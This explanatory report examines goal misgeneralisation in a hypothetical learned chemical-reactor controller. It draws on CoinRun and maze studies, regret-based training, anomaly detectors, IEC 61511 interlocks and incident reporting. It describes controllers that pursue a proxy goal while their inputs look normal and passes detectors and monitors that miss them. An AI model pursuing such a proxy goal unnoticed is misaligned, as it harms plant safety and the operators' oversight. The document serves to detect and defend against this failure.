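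Self-repair lacks that advantage. Lemmel and colleagues built ensembles that recovered most of their performance after a shifted sensor reading by training on their own consensus. When the researchers forced a different reading to zero, the best ensemble recovered only partly. They have not yet tested the method on a physical robot or with faults in several sensors at once. If every network in such an ensemble had learned to hold the jacket at 70 °C, the consensus would be to hold it there, and further training would reinforce that behaviour.

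### Training cases that separate the goal from the proxy

The best-known evidence that a few well-chosen cases can correct a goal comes from CoinRun, the game in which an agent ran past a coin that had moved. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They counted capability failures (the agent died or got stuck) separately from goal misgeneralisation (it reached the end of the level without the coin). Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly improved goal generalisation, and larger shares improved it further. They also estimated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even agents trained without any randomly placed coins missed it somewhat less often than that, so they weren't ignoring it completely.

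Their maze experiment was less encouraging. The researchers varied the size of the region around the corner where the cheese could appear during training, from 1 to 16, and agents kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large. Results on mazes with the cheese anywhere improved only as the region grew.

The reactor example may explain the difference, though Langosco and colleagues did not test this explanation. A corner-seeking agent loses little reward when the cheese is near the corner. Similarly, if the gap between core and jacket varied evenly between 9 and 11 °C in training, a controller that held the jacket at 70 °C would lose only a third of a point per step on average. If the gap was 10 °C in 98% of training steps and 18 °C in the other 2%, the same controller would lose an average of 0.02 × 8² = 1.28 points per step. A few cases that separate the goals widely can therefore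 matter more than many that barely separate them.

The 2% figure is not a general rule. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that a policy pursuing the proxy can be close to optimal on average if separating cases are rare enough. Suppose the reactor's engineers accept any controller that loses less than 1 point per step on average in training. The jacket controller loses 64 points in each separating step, so it passes if those steps make up less than 1/64, or about 1.6%, of training. In experiments with three simulated grid worlds, ordinary training on randomly generated levels produced wrong goals until separating levels made up about 10% of training in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third.

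The alternative that the researchers propose is to train on the cases where the policy has the most regret, defined as

regret = best achievable score − score obtained.

The jacket controller's regret on the new recipe is 64 points per step, however rarely the recipe occurs. An automated adversary that searches for high regret would keep choosing that recipe until the controller stopped holding the jacket at 70 °C. In theory, if a policy's worst-case regret is within a small margin of the lowest possible, the policy is also within that margin of optimal on any mix of the available cases. In one of the mazes, all the regret-based methods avoided the wrong goal when only 1% of the original levels distinguished it from the right goal.

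These methods have limits that matter for plants. The adversary requires the best achievable score, which it usually has to estimate from the highest score seen so far. In the most complex of the three worlds, these estimates made the more flexible of the two adversaries perform worse than ordinary random training. When the researchers supplied exact best scores, the same adversary worked even with only one separating level in 100,000.

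The adversary is also limited to cases its simulator can produce. If the plant simulator fixes the gap at 10 °C, searching won't reveal the jacket goal. Engineers have to make the gap adjustable first, and the reward has to be correct in unusual cases as well as common ones.

A language model may help identify the proxies to separate. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, showed GPT-4 Turbo the paths of a maze agent trained with cheese near the corner and asked how the agent's training might go wrong. In 80% of queries, the model identified that training did not distinguish the cheese from its location. The researchers then had the model compare pairs of paths from mazes with the cheese in random places and trained a new reward on its preferences. Further training with that reward improved goal generalisation in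 seven of ten settings, but made no difference when the cheese had always been in exactly the same place.

The last result suggests that a better reward is not enough if the agent's own training never separates the two goals. The first result is probably more useful for a plant, because a model could list quantities that moved together in training, and process engineers could check which of them can move independently in operation.

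### When a better plant model does harm

A fix meant to improve capability can make a wrong goal more harmful. Ngo and colleagues argue this for policies that plan with separate learned models of the environment and the reward. Such a policy takes the sequence of actions its reward model scores highest. If the reward model is biased, a more accurate environment model brings the policy closer to the wrong outcome.

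Suppose the reactor controller works this way, and its reward model gives the highest score to a jacket temperature of 70 °C. Errors in the controller's plant model make it miss that target under the new recipe, where the core is 18 °C hotter than the jacket.

| Plant model | Jacket | Core | Penalty per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error causes too much cooling | 64 °C | 82 °C | 4 |
| Accurate | 70 °C | 88 °C | 64 |
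| Error causes too little cooling | 76 °C | 94 °C | 196 |

Correcting the first error makes the penalty 16 times as large, because overcooling had been hiding the wrong goal. Correcting the last one cuts the penalty by two thirds. If the two errors were equally common, the average penalty would be 100, and an accurate model would reduce it to 64. A better plant model can therefore do harm, but this doesn't show that it usually will.

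Repairing a poor plant model can also remove a warning sign. If the model made the coolant flow swing, an operator would probably notice and switch to the fallback. After the repair, the flow would be smooth and the core would stay at 88 °C until somebody acted on the alarm. Engineers who suspect the controller has the wrong goal should therefore put an independent limit on the core temperature before they improve the plant model.

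### What novelty detectors miss

A novelty detector flags inputs unlike those in training so that a fallback controller can take over. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) describes one for a simulated particle accelerator in which a learned controller sets the strengths of 22 magnets. A neural network trained on 680,000 beam profiles compresses each profile into three numbers. The detector measures how far those numbers lie from the centre of the training data. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the fallback controller, which uses extremum seeking, takes over.

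When the researchers gradually moved one magnet by a metre, the distance rose from the usual 2–4 to about 5–6. The detector did not receive the magnet's position, so it picked up the change from the beam. Setting the threshold is a compromise, because a low one leads to early and frequent handovers, while a high one may delay the handover and leave the learned controller in charge for longer.

Distance from the training data is a reasonable warning of lost capability, but how well it warns of a wrong goal depends on what the detector measures. Suppose the reactor runs a recipe that releases heat 1.4 times as fast as the original. The gap between the core and jacket temperatures widens to 14 °C, so a controller that holds the jacket at 70 °C leaves the core at 84 °C. Assume that both temperatures occurred separately in training and that the gap usually stayed between 9.5 and 10.5 °C.

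| What the detector checks | What it finds | Does it respond? |
|---|---|---|
| Each temperature separately | Both are within their training ranges | No |
| The two temperatures together | The gap is eight times its usual variation from normal | Yes |
| The controller's internal signal | The jacket is on target, so the signal is zero, as in normal running | No |

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found a similar weakness in CoinRun. They let an agent with the wrong goal hand individual steps to an expert policy when some measure of uncertainty was high. The five measures based on the agent's action probabilities all improved the results, but the agent rarely handed over when it met the coin in the wrong place. Most handovers came at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin.

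A separate anomaly detector did better than the five measures based on the agent's action probabilities, especially when it used the agent's internal representation instead of the raw image. But it did no better than handing over control at random, which also clearly beat all five measures. The researchers suspect random handovers worked well because some came early, before the mistake.

To find out what was missing, they trained two handover policies directly on the test levels, which would be impossible in practice. The policy that received the image handed over 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one that received only the agent's internal representation handed over more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), and mostly near ledges. This suggests the agent's representation did not include the coin. A detector that relies on such a representation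 cannot detect that the coin has moved.

A detector that checks the right readings can still miss a wrong goal if the cases that distinguish it from the intended goal were present but rare in training. If 1% of the reactor's training had used the new recipe, a detector fitted to the same data might treat an 18 °C gap as familiar. The jacket controller would still have passed training with a loss of 0.64 points per step, and it would then have the wrong goal while its inputs looked ordinary.

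No general method for timing handovers has emerged. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. None was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best possible policy. The researchers did find a useful way to test handover rules before operating conditions change. They trained a deliberately weak copy of the agent on a few tasks, used the fully trained agent as the expert, and chose the rule that worked best for that pair. A plant could do the same with a controller trained on only one or two recipes. This would test the rule against capability failure, but the weak copy might not share the full controller's wrong goal.

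### Interlocks and independent limits

Interlocks do not depend on the diagnosis. The reactor's interlock stops the feed when the core reaches 95 °C, whether the controller is swinging the valve or holding the wrong temperature. But it protects only against the hazard at that limit. Neither the steady run at 88 °C nor the swinging run, which peaks at 89 °C, triggers it. A controller that holds the jacket at 70 °C would trigger it only with a recipe that releases at least 2.5 times the original heat. With recipes that release less, the controller could spoil every batch without triggering a shutdown.

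A limit on the intended outcome can fill that gap. Suppose a simple monitor reads a second core thermometer, which the learned controller does not read, and switches to the fallback when the core's average distance from 80 °C over 15 minutes exceeds 3 °C. That distance is 8 °C in the steady run and about 3.9 °C in the swinging run, so the monitor detects both. It also detects the controller that weights core and jacket equally and settles at 84 °C, just below the alarm. The monitor can protect product quality, but it doesn't replace an interlock.

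Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern the more formal protection. IEC 61508 applies in principle to any safety-related system that uses electrical, electronic or programmable equipment, and IEC 61511 is the version for process plants (IEC, 2022). According to IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), IEC 61511 covers the specification, design, installation, operation and maintenance of safety instrumented systems, so that people can rely on them to reach or maintain a safe state. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, treats IEC 61511 as relevant good practice. HSE also expects the operator of a major-hazard site to show a direct link between the safety system and the hazard it guards against (*Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*).

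The safety standard IEC 61511 limits how far a plant can rely on its ordinary control system, which would normally include a learned controller. According to Kenexis, a safety consultancy, clause 9.3 caps the credit for that system at a risk reduction factor of 10, so engineers can assume at best that it prevents nine in ten of the accidents it is supposed to prevent. If a hazard needs a factor of 1,000, other layers of protection have to provide at least 100. The clause also requires the layers to be independent, and clause 9.4 requires engineers to assess causes that could disable several at once.

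Kenexis adds that a standby control computer does not count as redundancy. The same reasoning applies to a spare copy of a learned controller, because a copy with the same weights has the same wrong goal. It also applies to shared sensors. If the fallback and learned controllers both rely on a core thermometer that reads 8 °C low, both will leave the core at 88 °C.

Plant owners also have to consider how often a faulty controller calls on the safety system. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, a guide on an engineering forum, advises that control system failures should not place more demands on the protective system than its designers expected. Suppose the reactor's safety system fails once in every 100 demands. With one demand every ten years, an accident would happen once in 1,000 years on average. If a faulty learned controller raised that to one demand a year, an accident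 would happen once in 100 years on average, even with the same safety system.

### The cost of repairing the wrong fault

This calculation uses invented numbers to show how sure an investigator needs to be of the diagnosis. Suppose the plant can afford only one remedy, either training across more operating conditions (the capability remedy) or training that separates the core from the jacket (the goal remedy). The table gives the expected number of repeat incidents per year.

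| True cause | After the capability remedy | After the goal remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If p is the probability that the controller has a wrong goal, the expected number of repeat incidents is

capability remedy: 0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.5 × p = 0.1 + 0.4p

goal remedy: 0.4 × (1 − p) + 0.1 × p = 0.4 − 0.3p.

The two remedies are equally good when 0.7p = 0.3, so the goal remedy is better when p, the probability of goal misgeneralisation, exceeds about 0.43. An investigator who puts the odds at 55 to 45 in favour of capability failure should still choose the goal remedy.

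The threshold falls if a wrong goal does more damage, for example because the controller runs smoothly and the problem takes longer to discover. If each repeat incident caused by a wrong goal costs three times as much as one caused by incompetence, the expected cost becomes 0.4 − 0.1p with the goal remedy and 0.1 + 1.4p with the other remedy. The goal remedy is better when p exceeds 0.20.

| Probability of a wrong goal | Capability remedy, equal costs | Goal remedy, equal costs | Capability remedy, triple cost | Goal remedy, triple cost |
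|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 1.22 | 0.32 |

The value of further testing follows from the same numbers. At p = 0.43 with equal costs, either remedy leaves about 0.27 repeat incidents a year. A perfect diagnosis would cut that to 0.1, preventing roughly one incident every six years. For most plants, a few days of simulator tests would cost much less than the incidents prevented. If p were 0.02, the diagnosis would hardly change the expected result, and the money might be better spent on the repair.

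Even if a plant can apply both remedies, the order matters. Ngo and colleagues' argument supports correcting the goal first, or at least putting the independent limit on the core in place before improving the controller's skill.

### What to do before the diagnosis is settled

Some measures are worthwhile under either diagnosis. The plant can stay on the fallback controller or return to the original recipe, which restores the 10 °C gap. If the learned controller has to keep running, its permitted range should limit the gap as well as each temperature, because a wrong goal can do harm while both temperatures look normal. Engineers should also check other reactors that use the same weights, because a recipe change might cause the same incident there.

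Engineers should save the controller's original weights, memory state and complete logs before retraining it, because retraining may destroy the evidence they need to choose a repair. If the controller keeps learning in service, they should switch off that learning for the same reason.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. Until they have informed the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Like the Act's logging duty, the reporting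 duty may have little practical effect on plants until the postponed rules for high-risk systems apply.

### Evidence for a restart

An alarm that stops after a repair is poor evidence that the repair worked, because going back to the old recipe would also stop it. Before a restart, the plant should have evidence relevant to the suspected cause. The table is a proposal based on the tests and remedies above, not a requirement from a standard.

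| Suspected cause | Evidence to obtain before the restart |
|---|---|
| Capability failure | The repaired controller stays stable across the full permitted range, including winter water, noisy sensors and slow valves |
| Goal misgeneralisation | It holds the core at 80 °C with gaps that it did not meet in retraining |
| Not settled | Both of the above, and the independent monitor works in a live test |

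Testing at unfamiliar temperature gaps is important because a controller might learn one correct response for each training recipe. If the engineers retrained it with gaps of 10 and 18 °C, they could test it at 5, 14 and 22 °C.

The number of runs also matters, because a short record without failures, such as 35 days, is weak evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% per run takes at least 59 independent runs without a failure (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). That many runs are practical in a simulator but not in most plants, and the simulated result applies only to the conditions sampled and only as far as the simulator is accurate.

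The fallback should not return control automatically during this period. Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks* advises that protective trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification, and the same caution makes sense for a suspect learned controller. At restart, the controller can first calculate commands that the plant does not apply. It can then run the original recipe with an operator present, and move to the new recipe only after the independent thermometer has shown the core staying at 80 °C.
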